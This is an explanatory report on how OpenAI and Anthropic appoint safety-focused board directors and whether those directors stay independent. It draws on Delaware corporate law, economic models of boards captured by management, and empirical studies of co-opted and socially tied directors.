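# How frontier AI companies choose safety-focused directors, and whether those directors stay independent

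## What lab boards are and what independence means

A board of directors is the group with final legal authority over a company. At some frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI, certain directors also have a mandate to protect safety when it conflicts with profit. Whether these directors make a difference depends on who picks them and whether they can and do oppose the company's managers, founders and investors.

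The question matters because AI may seriously harm people who never dealt with the company that built it. The law has also not caught up with the technology, as Anthropic argued when it set up its safety arrangement. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and wrote that developers could reduce it by slowing down on their own. As of December 2026, two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have safety mandates written into their governance. Google and Meta, where founders control the votes, are useful comparisons.

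### What a board does

Most large American companies register in Delaware, so Delaware law sets most of the rules for their boards. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board either manages the company's business or directs the people who do. Most directors work part-time and leave daily work to executives, and their most important power is over those executives. *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's guide for general readers, lists hiring and firing executives among the board's own decisions, along with long-term plans and strategy. Some major transactions also need a shareholder vote.

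Shareholders generally cannot dismiss a chief executive without the board. In a dispute described in *Removing Directors in Private Companies by Written Consent?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018), shareholders tried to do so by written consent, and the court held that only the board could fire officers.

A board normally acts by majority vote. It can hand work to a committee of its members, which may exercise most of the board's powers if the board's resolution or the company's bylaws allow it. A committee with "safety" in its name may therefore have the power to stop a product, or only to write recommendations.

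Directors are fiduciaries, which Lumen Learning's textbook defines as people who hold power for someone else's benefit. They owe a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in good faith for the company and its shareholders rather than themselves, and a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide. Judges enforce the duty of care lightly. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a decision that turned out badly if most of the directors had no conflicting interest and acted carefully and in good faith. Directors may also rely in good faith on what the company's officers tell them. The state's guide says they should read such information critically, but courts usually step in only for gross negligence, so a director who asks management few questions runs little legal risk.

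### How directors gain and lose their seats

Shareholders elect directors for one-year terms unless the company has staggered its elections, as the Delaware Court of Chancery explained in *Roven v. Cotter*. At most large companies, a nominating committee of directors proposes one candidate for each seat, and shareholders approve the list. Anyone who can suggest candidates to that committee, including the chief executive, has influence over who joins the board well before the vote.

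Only shareholders, not fellow directors, can remove a director. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* illustrates this rule with a 2010 case, *Kurtz v. Holbrook*. Shareholders normally don't need cause to remove a director, but they usually do if board elections are staggered.

A company may also give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, and then only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. Both labs built their safety arrangements on this right. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the business, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects the four Class T directors on the seven-member board. In each case the body that chooses a director can also remove them, so a director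 who wants to stay has a reason to keep that body content.

### Public benefit corporations

Directors of a conventional Delaware company may consider other people's interests only as far as this benefits shareholders financially, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). OpenAI Group and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, a for-profit form that Delaware created in 2013. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public purpose stated in the charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

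The duty to balance gives directors more freedom than it takes away. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a director satisfies it with any informed, disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment might approve. Only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue over the balance a board strikes, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less.

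A Delaware judge ruled on the duties of public benefit corporation directors for the first time on July 29, 2026. The case concerned a financing that would raise investors' stake in a company from about 25% to nearly 85%, and he dismissed other shareholders' claims against the directors who negotiated it. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) concludes that a board which acts rationally, on good information and without conflicts should have significant protection. Simmerman helped Anthropic design its Trust, so she is not a detached observer, but the wording of the statute supports her reading.

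That protection means a board could hold back a profitable model on safety grounds with little fear of a shareholder suit, but it could also let commercial interests win about as safely. Anthropic acknowledges in its own account of the Trust that the corporate form permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public.

### Who counts as a safety-focused director

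"Safety-focused" can mean that a director has a legal duty to put safety first, has expertise in AI risk, or sits on a safety committee. The same director often meets one of these criteria but not another.

When OpenAI Group's directors decide safety and security matters, they must consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained this condition in 2025, when they allowed OpenAI to restructure. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that opposed the restructuring, calls it the most important concession they won, and Claims Journal (2026) describes it in similar terms. The duty applies to every director, whatever their background, including David Vélez, who founded the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs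 the bank BNY. Both joined the boards of the Foundation and the Group in July 2026. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, took their appointment as a sign that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Anthropic's directors have a weaker duty, since they must balance safety against other interests but need not put it first. Class T directors owe the same duty as the rest and differ only in who elected them. One of them, Vas Narasimhan, comes from the drug industry. When Anthropic announced his appointment, its president, Daniela Amodei, cited his role in bringing more than 35 new medicines to patients under heavy regulation. That experience is somewhat relevant, but it is not expertise in AI risk. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the company's share prospectus, concluded that the Trust looks like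 a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

Paul Christiano did early work on training AI systems from human feedback and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI in line with human interests. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI and can halt model releases. He and the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, are non-voting observers on the board of OpenAI Group. They can vote in the committee on whether to hold back a model, but they can't vote on the Group's budgets or commercial strategy, which affect how much pressure there is to release it.

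A seat on a safety committee gives outsiders the least evidence of a director's independence. The four directors on OpenAI's first Safety and Security Committee included Sam Altman, the chief executive whose projects the committee was to review (OpenAI, 2024).

### Formal and actual independence

Inside directors are executives of the company, and outside directors have their main work elsewhere. An outside director is not always independent. *Setting the Record Straight* (Clarke, 2006) gives the example of a partner in a law firm whose major client is the company. The partner is an outside director, but most definitions would not count him as independent. A "disinterested" director has no personal stake in the particular decision at hand. Clarke objects that scholars apply findings about one kind of director to another. He cites a study that used data on outside directors in Japan to challenge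 beliefs about independent directors, although most of the people in the data worked full-time for the company on whose board they sat.

Formal independence means meeting a written rule, such as having no job at the company and receiving no large payments from it. Actual independence means being willing and able to oppose management, founders or investors when the mandate calls for it. The law has concentrated on formal independence. *The Fetishization of Independence*, a law review article, objects that this treats the absence of ties as an end in itself. It argues that a part-time director who has limited contact with the company is not inherently better at serving its shareholders than an insider.

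*Independence Reconceived* (Hill and Nili, 2024) points out that some of the most scandal-ridden companies had boards made up mostly of independent directors. It gives several reasons why a director without ties might still defer to management. Management knows more. Challenging management is unpleasant, and a director who does it may lose the seat or the chance of others. Directors who run companies themselves may like a norm of deference because they hope their own boards will follow it.

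Hill and Nili also distinguish three problems that directors are meant to catch. Executives may enrich themselves at the company's expense. They may push a plan that benefits them and that they sincerely believe is good for the company. Or everyone at the top may miss a danger, as at General Motors, where reports of faulty ignition switches did not reach top management or the board in a form that showed how serious the fault was. A director's lack of ties helps mainly against self-enrichment. Disputes over AI safety will more often resemble the other two problems. A chief executive who wants to release a model probably believes the release is right, and a director who doubts it needs the knowledge to explain why and the nerve to persist.

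Outsiders can check formal independence against documents. Actual independence is harder to check because it shows only when a director disagrees with someone powerful, and most boardroom disagreement stays private. A long run of unanimous votes might be a sign of capture, where overseers come to serve those they are meant to oversee. But it might equally mean that managers dropped their worst ideas before the meeting, or that the directors thought management was right.

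### Independent of whom?

Rules on independence mostly concern directors' ties to management. Management can influence directors through nominations, pay and control over the information they receive. At OpenAI Group, the board itself decides whether an outside relationship compromises a director's independence, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain was still asking the company to explain its standard.

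Founders can have influence over directors even without an executive job. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the co-founders' joint company holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of every director whom the Trust does not choose. Because one holder has over half the votes for directors, Anthropic is a "controlled company" and may skip some of the stock exchange's independence rules. Class T directors do not need the founders' votes, but Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, who elect their own successors. In *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

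Investors sometimes have their own board seat. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong, reports that in October 2026, before Anthropic's shares began trading, holders of its preferred stock elected one director, Yasmin Razavi. Directors paid in shares also have a financial interest in the company, though a weaker one than investors have.

Customer relationships are easier to overlook. Vélez and Vince both run companies that buy enough from OpenAI that it profiles them on its website, and Not For Private Gain describes this as a possible conflict of interest. A director whose company is a customer may want early access to the newest model and good terms.

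A director may also depend on the state. Christiano remains a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models. He has committed to stay out of all OpenAI-related matters and all model evaluations there. This protects the government's work from his role at OpenAI. It does less to protect his independence as a director if the government wants a model released or held back and he disagrees.

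A director's ties to the funders and social circle he came from are the hardest to write a rule about. Anthropic's first five trustees included Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, and Zach Robinson, then interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity that housed projects of the effective altruism movement. Many early AI safety researchers shared employers, funders and friends with the founders of the labs. A director from that circle may find it awkward to vote against people he has known for years, even if they have never paid him. But much of the expertise in AI risk comes from the same circle, so a rule that excluded such ties would exclude many of the people best able to judge a safety case.

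### What kinds of evidence there are

No single kind of evidence settles whether safety-focused directors stay independent. Economic models can predict what a chief executive with a say in nominations would do under certain assumptions. Statistical studies can test such predictions on thousands of boards, but nearly all of them are at ordinary companies without a safety mandate. Researchers who interview directors or read minutes learn more directly what board members know and say, but from far smaller samples. Court rulings show which ties judges take seriously.

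The labs' governing documents establish who has which power, but not whether anyone will use it. Appointment records show where directors came from, who chose them and where they went afterwards. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. That episode is the most direct test so far of whether a lab's board can enforce an unwelcome decision, but it is a single case, and people who were there still dispute what happened. The safety committees' records come closest to showing oversight in practice, because they include the delays the committees asked for and the releases they allowed, but the companies decide how much of that record the public sees.

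## Theory: how a chief executive's influence over nominations affects oversight

At many companies the chief executive has a say in who joins the board that oversees her. Economists have modeled the consequences, and three of their models explain why a board may lose its independence over time, why an independent board may hear less from management, and why directors with doubts may not voice them. All three concern ordinary companies whose boards serve shareholders, so some of their conclusions change when the board's job is safety.

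### A successful chief executive gets a friendlier board

In *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (1998), the economists Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach model how the chief executive and the existing directors bargain over who fills board vacancies. In their model, the directors don't know how able the chief executive is and have to learn it from results.

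The company first does well or badly under the chief executive, and the directors revise their opinion of her ability. They can then replace her. If they keep her, she and the directors bargain over her pay and who sits on the board. The board then decides whether to investigate her ability further, which takes effort, and it may dismiss her because of what it finds. Final profits depend on the ability of whoever is then in charge.

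Independence in this model means willingness to take on the burden of that investigation, so it is closer to actual than to formal independence. *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008) points out that directors with professional or social ties to the chief executive would presumably find it harder to investigate her.

The chief executive gets benefits from her job that money can't fully replace, and a further investigation can only raise her risk of losing it. She therefore wants a less independent board, while the directors want to keep the independence they have. The outcome depends on how she compares with her possible successors. If she has done well, the board would struggle to find anyone as good, so she can ask for concessions. A newly hired replacement has no such leverage under the model's assumption that many candidates compete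 for the job.

In the model, directors mostly give up some independence rather than pay the chief executive more. A board regards its current level of independence as the right one, and a small step away from that level causes the directors little loss, whereas every extra dollar of salary costs a full dollar. Suppose, for illustration, that the directors' loss equals the square of the distance from their preferred level. A shift of 0.1 then causes a loss of 0.01, but a pay rise of 0.1 causes a loss of 0.1. After the concession, the new board regards its own, lower level as right, so a further small concession would also seem to involve little loss.

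*Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 2003) lists eight testable predictions of the model, including that board independence declines over a chief executive's tenure and that boards are more likely to add independent directors after poor results. Researchers now measure part of the decline through co-option, the share of a board's directors who joined after the current chief executive took office.

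The decline in oversight may be reasonable, since directors accept it to keep a valuable chief executive. Adams and colleagues argue more generally that a board structure that looks poor may be the best available answer to a company's problems, because competition pushes companies to correct known faults. This defence is weaker for AI safety, because competition pushes companies to avoid losing their owners' money, but not necessarily to avoid endangering other people. Chief executives also become hard to replace mainly because of commercial results. A company that grew quickly by skimping on safety would look successful until something went wrong, so its chief executive could win a more lenient board when the company needed a stricter one.

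### A stricter board may hear less

Directors both advise and monitor management, and they rely on the chief executive for information in both roles. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005; published in a journal in 2007) analyzes what happens when the two roles conflict.

Shareholders choose a board with a level of independence between 0 and 1. The company then faces an unusual decision, such as whether to enter a new line of business, and the chief executive prefers a different option from the one that is best for shareholders. With probability *c*, she alone has relevant company-specific information, so *c* measures the information asymmetry. She decides whether to share what she knows. The board gathers some information of its own and chooses how hard to monitor. With probability *π*, the monitoring succeeds and the board imposes its preferred option. Otherwise, the chief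 executive chooses after hearing the board's advice.

In Adams and Ferreira's model, the chief executive welcomes the board's advice because it makes the company more valuable and leaves her in control. She dislikes interference, partly because she prefers a different option from the board's and partly because she enjoys being in charge. Sharing information gets her better advice, but it also helps the board overrule her. Adams and Ferreira assume that monitoring is easier for more independent boards, so these boards monitor harder. Beyond a certain level of independence, the chief executive keeps her information to herself. Shareholders may then do better with a friendlier board, which interferes less and so learns more from her.

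Adams and Ferreira give two reasons why a board might not punish a chief executive who withholds information: part-time directors may not know what information they need, and a chief executive who reports nothing may have nothing to report. Both obstacles should be smaller for AI safety than for corporate strategy, because a safety committee can specify in advance which test results it wants before each release, and management then has to account for any that are missing.

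Another option is to separate the board's advisory and monitoring roles. In several European countries, a supervisory board monitors management and a different board runs the company. Adams and Ferreira find that under this arrangement the chief executive no longer has to weigh better advice against more interference, and rules that make boards more independent need not hurt shareholders. They suggest that an audit committee can do some of the work of a supervisory board. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee partly separates the roles in the same way. However, separation mainly protects the flow of information to the advisers. A committee that only monitors can offer a chief executive little in return for candour, so it needs its own ways of getting information.

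*Biased Boards* (2024), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Tim Baldenius, Xiaojing Meng and Lin Qiu, summarises a later model in which friendly boards communicate better with the chief executive, but antagonistic boards have a stronger incentive to search for information themselves. In this model, the best board for shareholders is friendly or unbiased if the chief executive is well informed, and antagonistic or unbiased if she is less well informed. Boards should also be less friendly where information is easy to acquire. Managers at an AI company know much more about its models than its directors do, which counts against an antagonistic board unless the directors can easily get the same information.

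### A worked example

Suppose a company is about to release an AI model with a 10% chance of a serious flaw. Management's tests always reveal the flaw if it exists, but the board learns of it only if management reports it. Releasing the model without fixing the flaw would do 100 units of harm, all to people outside the company.

If management reports the flaw, the directors help to repair it, which halves the harm and is worth 20 units to management. But the board may also halt the release, which prevents all the harm but means management loses 50 units. Let *s* be the probability that the board halts a release it knows to be flawed.

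Management gains 20 from reporting a flaw and expects to lose 50*s*, so it reports as long as *s* is no higher than 20/50, or 40%. A board at exactly that level hears about every flaw, and the expected harm per release is 10% × 60% × 50, or 3 units. A slightly stricter board hears about none, so it cannot act on them, and the expected harm rises to 10% × 100, or 10 units. Even a board that never halts anything does better, because it hears about the flaws and helps to repair them.

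| Chance that the board halts a release it knows to be flawed | Does management report flaws to a board that relies on it? | Expected harm if the board relies on reports | Expected harm if the board sees the test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Yes | 5 | 5 |
| 20% | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| 40% | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| 60% | No | 10 | 2 |
| 100% | No | 10 | 0 |

If the board can see the test results directly, the trade-off disappears. Management can't avoid a halt by keeping quiet, so it may as well report the flaw and get the help. A stricter board then always reduces harm.

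The access doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the board finds the flaw unaided with probability *q*, but too late to help management. Management now reports if 50*s*(1 − *q*) is at most 20. If the board finds half of all flaws unaided, the cut-off for *s* rises from 40% to 80%. If it finds 60% of them, management reports every flaw even to a board that always halts.

A board with the power to block releases could get a similar result by refusing to approve any AI model until it has seen the full test results. Managers with a sound model would show them, so a refusal would suggest a flaw. The board would have to stick to this rule even when a delay was expensive and the model was probably fine.

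The numbers are invented, and at a real company reports would probably thin out gradually rather than stop at one point. Access to test results is also of little use if management decides which tests to run, because directors would learn nothing from tests that were never run. They would need some control over the testing and enough expertise to understand the results.

### Directors with doubts may stay silent

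A director who knows about a problem still has to raise it. *Board effectiveness and board dissent* (Warther, 1998) models a board of two members in which the chief executive can remove a hostile director. Each director privately receives some evidence about how good management is, and one who reveals unfavourable evidence may lose his seat if he turns out to be in the minority.

A simplified calculation shows why a director might keep quiet. Suppose he can remove a bad chief executive only if his colleague joins him, and he will lose his seat if she doesn't. If he values the removal at 1 unit and his seat at 3, speaking up is worthwhile only if he puts the chance of her support above 3/(1 + 3), or 75%. Two directors who both want the chief executive gone will therefore stay silent if each puts the chance of the other's support at 60%. The board's votes will often be unanimous in management's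 favour, even when both directors are unhappy.

*A Theory of Corporate Boards and Forced CEO Turnover* (Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu, 2012) models the same problem on larger boards. Directors in the model own shares, so they lose money if a bad chief executive stays. They are also penalized if they vote against her and fail, for example because she blocks their renomination or other boards come to see them as troublemakers. If that penalty is large enough compared with the loss on their shares, the board keeps her even when most directors privately think she is bad. Members of a larger board collectively have more information, but more of them must vote against her to remove her. Insiders know more than outsiders but have more to lose by dissenting.

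Discussion among directors before a vote doesn't necessarily help, because the chief executive may find out who criticised her. A secret ballot doesn't necessarily help either, because she can try to replace the whole board.

Bad public news makes directors who doubt the chief executive more confident that others will join them. When the news is good, they expect their colleagues to support the chief executive, so they may suppress doubts they would otherwise have voiced. This helps explain why some boards act only after the damage is obvious to everyone. Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu argue that similar reasoning applies to other yes-or-no decisions, such as acquisitions, provided that dissenters suffer less when they win. A vote on releasing an AI model would also fit this reasoning.

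This mechanism is weaker for Anthropic's Class T directors because they depend on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, not management, for their seats. They may still worry about their reputation with other companies.

### What changes when the goal is safety

The usual remedies for weak oversight are financial. In Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's model, directors who own more shares are more willing to dissent, and the post on CLS Blue Sky Blog recommends giving the chief executive shares to curb empire-building and encourage her to talk to the board. Neither remedy does much to prevent harm to people outside the company. Owning shares could even make directors less cautious if holding back a profitable AI model would lower the share price.

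Making the company legally liable for the harm would do more. In the worked example, management valued help repairing a flaw at only 20 units because the harm fell on other people. If liability raised that value to 50, management would report flaws to even the strictest board.

Serious failures are also rare, so a good record is weak evidence of caution. Suppose each release has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe under a careless chief executive and a 0.1% chance under a careful one. If a director initially thinks the two types are equally likely, ten releases without a catastrophe should make the director only about 52% confident that the chief executive is careful. Over the same ten releases, the company's revenue may have multiplied, increasing her bargaining power. In Hermalin and Weisbach's terms, the board has learned far more about her commercial ability than about her caution.

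Adams and colleagues describe a model by Dominguez-Martinez and co-authors in which a board may benefit from letting a chief executive pursue a bad project, because the outcome shows how able she is. This can make sense for an ordinary company if a failed project costs some money, but not if the failure could be catastrophic and irreversible.

Share prices leave out much of the harm that a safety-focused director is there to prevent, because investors can't lose more than they put in, no matter how many other people a failure hurts. If the price rises when a model comes out, that good news may also discourage a director who has doubts from speaking.

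All this strengthens the case for strict oversight of safety. Adams and Ferreira's warning still applies, since a strict board that depends on management for information may end up knowing less. But the remedy seems to be giving directors their own sources of information rather than picking friendlier directors.

### Predictions that could be checked at AI companies

Public appointment records allow a rough test of Hermalin and Weisbach's model. If the model fits, directors who join after rapid growth or a large funding round should have closer ties to the chief executive than directors who join after a setback. The pattern should be weaker for seats that a separate body fills, such as Anthropic's Class T seats. A founder who controls the votes doesn't need to bargain, so the model hardly applies there. It may also fit the OpenAI Foundation less well, since economists have studied nonprofit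 boards much less than corporate ones.

Adams and Ferreira's model implies that management will volunteer less to a safety committee, or report problems later, once the committee has shown that it will halt releases. This should not happen if the committee has its own testers or sees the results directly. To check this, a researcher would need the committee's minutes, or at least a comparison of the problems management reported to it with those that came to light in other ways. A fall in reports could also mean that the company had fixed more flaws before they reached the committee.

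If Warther is right, directors who dissent alone should leave their boards sooner than their colleagues, and directors whom management can't remove should dissent more often. Unanimous votes are ambiguous, so the timing of objections would be better evidence. Objecting only after a problem becomes public fits Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's account of boards that wait for visible damage. Objections made before the problem became public would count against that account.

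## Statistical studies of how directors are chosen

If the models are right, directors whom a chief executive helped choose should be slower to dismiss her and more willing to pay her well. Economists have tested this on thousands of listed American companies. Most of their results fit the prediction, but it is harder to show that the way directors are chosen causes weak oversight than to show that the two are correlated.

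### Why cause and effect are hard to separate

Directors are not assigned to companies at random, which makes their effects hard to identify. If a researcher finds that chief executives with friendly boards earn more, the boards may have been generous, but a very successful chief executive could also have won both the higher pay and the friendly board, as Hermalin and Weisbach's bargaining model implies. Companies also often add independent directors after bad results, which can make independence look harmful.

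Following the same company over time removes the effect of lasting differences between companies, but not the effect of other changes at the company that coincide with a change in its board. Events that alter the board for reasons unrelated to the company's results, such as a new regulation or a director's death, give better evidence. These events are rare, so the studies that use them often have small samples.

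### Chief executives who take part in selection

In the 1990s, many American chief executives sat on the committee that nominated directors. *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members* (Shivdasani and Yermack, 1999) used American data from 1994 to 1996 and counted a chief executive as involved if she sat on the nominating committee or the company had none. It found that companies with an involved chief executive appointed fewer independent outsiders and more "gray" directors, who are outsiders with a conflict of interest. When these companies did appoint an independent director, their share prices reacted less favourably than other companies' did, apparently because investors expected less from a director whom the chief executive had helped to pick.

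The main weakness is that the board itself had allowed the chief executive to sit on the committee. A dominant chief executive might have obtained both the committee seat and the friendly directors, and keeping her off the committee would then have changed little. The share prices also reflect only what investors expected, not how the directors later behaved.

This measure of influence soon stopped working. After stock exchange rules of 2002 required fully independent nominating committees, the share of companies counted as having an involved chief executive fell from about 54% in 1998 to 1.9% in 2010, according to *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014). Actual influence probably fell much less. Coles and colleagues argue that chief executives at least approve the list of candidates, and *Co-opted Boards and Corporate Cash Holdings* (2023) describes them as still often deeply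 involved in recruiting directors.

A company can also get a sympathetic board by choosing people who already admire it. *Hiring Cheerleaders* (Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy, 2012) examines sell-side analysts who later joined the boards of companies they had covered. Sell-side analysts advise investors on which shares to buy, so these people had put their opinions of the company on record before they had a board seat to protect. The future directors said "buy" or "strong buy" in 82.0% of their recommendations, compared with 56.9% for all other analysts. They had also performed worse than other analysts, so the companies do not seem to have chosen them for their judgment.

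Companies that appointed these analysts to their boards were more likely to have managers on the nominating committee. After the appointments, the companies paid their chief executives more and did more "earnings management" (using accounting choices to make profits look better). All the appointed analysts counted as independent under the rules.

Few directors are former analysts, however, so the results may not apply to other appointments. Analysts who think badly of a company are also less likely to accept a seat on its board, which may explain some of the gap. The new directors may not have caused the later rise in pay.

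### Co-option

Coles and colleagues replaced the question of who sits on the nominating committee with a simpler one about dates. Their measure is

co-option = (directors who joined the board after the chief executive took office) ÷ (all directors on the board).

One study measures co-option, the share of a board's directors who joined after the chief executive took office, on a scale from 0 to 1. The assumption is that directors feel some loyalty to the chief executive under whom they joined, even if they meet every formal test of independence. The sample has about 18,000 yearly observations from 1996 to 2010, covering companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and small American listed companies. On average, 69% of directors were formally independent, but 47% were co-opted. Only about a third of seats belonged to independent directors who had joined before the chief executive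 took office.

Boards normally become more likely to dismiss a chief executive when the company's shares do badly. In the study's best-known result, Coles and colleagues found that this link was almost two-thirds weaker when co-option was one standard deviation above its average, or about three more co-opted seats on a ten-member board. The link nearly vanished on fully co-opted boards. The proportion of independent directors made no significant difference to the link.

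The finding is that co-opted boards' dismissals had less to do with results, not that these boards dismissed two-thirds fewer people. In the same regressions, forced departures were more common overall when co-option was higher, perhaps because co-option tends to peak just before a chief executive leaves. The finding also depends on a rough definition of dismissal, because companies rarely admit to firing anyone. The study treats every chief executive who left before 60 as forced out, so it counts a 55-year-old who left for a better job as dismissed, but not a 62-year-old whom the board fired.

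The same increase in co-option was associated with 7% higher pay for the chief executive, about $345,000 a year, but that pay was not tied more closely to the share price. Investment in buildings and equipment was 3% higher, though this result disappeared when the researchers compared companies in the same industry instead of comparing each company with itself over time.

When Coles and colleagues split the co-opted directors by whether they were formally independent, the independent ones accounted for most of the results. Boards paid the chief executive less and responded more strongly to poor returns when they had more independent directors who had joined before the chief executive. Coles and colleagues suggest that earlier research found so little benefit from independent directors because it grouped those who joined before the chief executive with those who joined after.

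Co-option rises with a chief executive's tenure, so it might only reflect the power that comes with long service. The researchers found similar results when they controlled for tenure and when they used only the part of co-option that tenure could not predict. They also ruled out the possibility that co-opted boards were lenient only because their members were new to the job.

To get closer to cause and effect, they used another of the 2002 stock exchange rules, which required a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short had to add some, and each new director raised co-option because the chief executive was already in office. The rule therefore raised co-option at these companies whether or not the chief executive had been successful. The effect on pay remained. The effect on dismissal was in the same direction but only weakly significant, and the effect on investment was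 not significant.

This test is complicated by other reforms that arrived at the same time, including fully independent pay committees. Coles and colleagues estimated the effect of those reforms from companies that already had independent majorities and assumed it was the same elsewhere, but it may well have been larger at companies whose boards had many insiders. The estimated effect on pay was also nearly four times as large as in the main analysis, so the exact figure is hard to trust.

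### Social ties that the rules miss

A director may have been close to the chief executive long before joining the board. *It pays to have friends* (Hwang and Kim, 2009) found that 87% of the boards in its sample were independent by the conventional test, which looks for financial and family ties. Only 62% were independent when social ties to the chief executive were also counted. Boards that passed both tests paid their chief executives less, linked pay more closely to performance and were more likely to replace them after poor results. However, the study compared different companies, and chief executives with many friends in business may differ from others in ways that also affect their pay.

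Fracassi and Tate (2012), in *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, used a larger sample of 2,083 companies and 20,189 directors from 2000 to 2007. They counted a director as tied to the chief executive if the two

- currently worked together elsewhere, usually as directors of another company;
- had worked at the same company in the past;
- had attended the same school and graduated within a year of each other; or
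- both had an active role in the same club, charity or similar organisation.

About 16% of directors in a typical year had at least one such tie, most often through past jobs or outside activities. At the bank Citi, 56% of directors had one in 2001.

More powerful chief executives tended to have more ties to new directors. Fracassi and Tate measured power mainly by counting the provisions in a company's charter that protect managers from shareholders. A one-standard-deviation increase in that count went with 18% more ties between the chief executive and new directors. However, power and the other factors in the analysis together explained only 2% to 4% of the variation in ties.

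To test whether directors' ties to the chief executive harm companies, Fracassi and Tate studied 967 cases in which an independent director died or reached the company's mandatory retirement age. In 151 of them, the director had such a tie. Over the following years, the company's market value relative to its book assets rose about 7% more after a tied director left than after an untied one did. This is the most persuasive design among the five main studies, because neither deaths nor fixed retirement ages depend on how the company is doing. But only 17 of the 151 tied directors died, and the difference was significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard. Some of the rise also came before the year of departure. Fracassi and Tate suggest that directors who were ill may have stopped being active earlier.

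The increase was concentrated in companies where shareholders had few rights, though the difference between the two groups of companies was not statistically significant. This pattern would make sense if shareholders can partly make up for a weak board. Companies whose directors had many ties to the chief executive also made more acquisitions and worse ones. Their average bid cost their shareholders $473 million, $354 million more than the average bid by other companies. The reforms of 2002 made boards formally more independent, but Fracassi and Tate found no significant drop in ties to the chief executive.

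Later research complicates this account. In *Network connections, CEO compensation and involuntary turnover*, Balsam, Kwack and Lee (2017) found that chief executives earned more when they and their directors had a friend in common, but not when they were friends with the directors themselves. Chief executives with either kind of tie were forced out less often. The researchers suggest that directors with obvious ties avoid generous pay deals for fear of outrage. If they are right, disclosure may restrain directors on visible matters such as pay, but less so on decisions that outsiders can't easily judge.

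A company can create a tie to an independent director by donating to a charity affiliated with that director. *Affiliated Corporate Donations and Director Independence* examines such donations. Chief executives received more excess pay when the donations went to charities connected to members of the committee that set their pay. An AI company that funded a director's research nonprofit would create a similar tie.

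It is also hard to tell from two people's CVs how close they are. Fortune (2026) reported that Paul Gompers and three co-authors studied Wall Street careers and found that a shared university mattered little compared with having played on the same varsity team. Although the study covers hiring by banks rather than boards, it suggests that a count of shared schools would include many people who hardly know each other, and that years of close work together deserve more weight.

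### The case for ties

A chief executive may appoint people she knows because she can tell which of them are good. She may also share more information with friendly directors, as in Adams and Ferreira's model. *Network connections within committees and board governance effectiveness* (2022) summarises the research on social ties as finding that ties to the chief executive help information reach the board and improve its advice but weaken its monitoring.

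High pay can also have causes other than a captured board. *The Price of a CEO's Rolodex* (Engelberg, Gao and Parsons, 2012) found that each additional connection a chief executive had to an executive or director at another company was associated with about $17,000 more in pay. This premium was unrelated to several measures of how well the company was governed. Companies may therefore be paying for useful contacts, and a chief executive with many contacts is also more likely to know her own directors. That could explain part of Hwang and Kim's result on pay, but it explains their result on dismissal less well.

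Directors' contacts can also be valuable. *Directors as Connectors* compares companies whose directors had ties to the winners of close elections for state governor with those whose directors had ties to the losers. Chance largely decides a close election, so this comparison is closer to a real experiment than most research on boards. The winners' companies gained 4.1% in value relative to the losers' and were more likely to receive state subsidies, loans and tax credits. This does not contradict Fracassi and Tate, because the ties were to politicians rather than to the chief executive. Shareholders benefited, but the taxpayers who funded the subsidies might not consider the result a benefit.

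The strongest evidence in favour of co-option comes from innovation. *The bright side of co-opted boards* found that companies with more co-opted directors innovated more, mainly because of co-opted directors who were formally independent. As in Coles and colleagues' study, these boards tied the chief executive's pay and job less closely to results, but the paper gives the opposite interpretation, that managers who don't fear for their jobs are freer to try things that may fail. *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*, a review of the field, describes the same disagreement, with some researchers seeing co-option as a sensible way to encourage risk-taking and others seeing directors protecting a friend. Coles and colleagues themselves reported preliminary signs that co-option went with higher company value where research and specialised skills mattered most.

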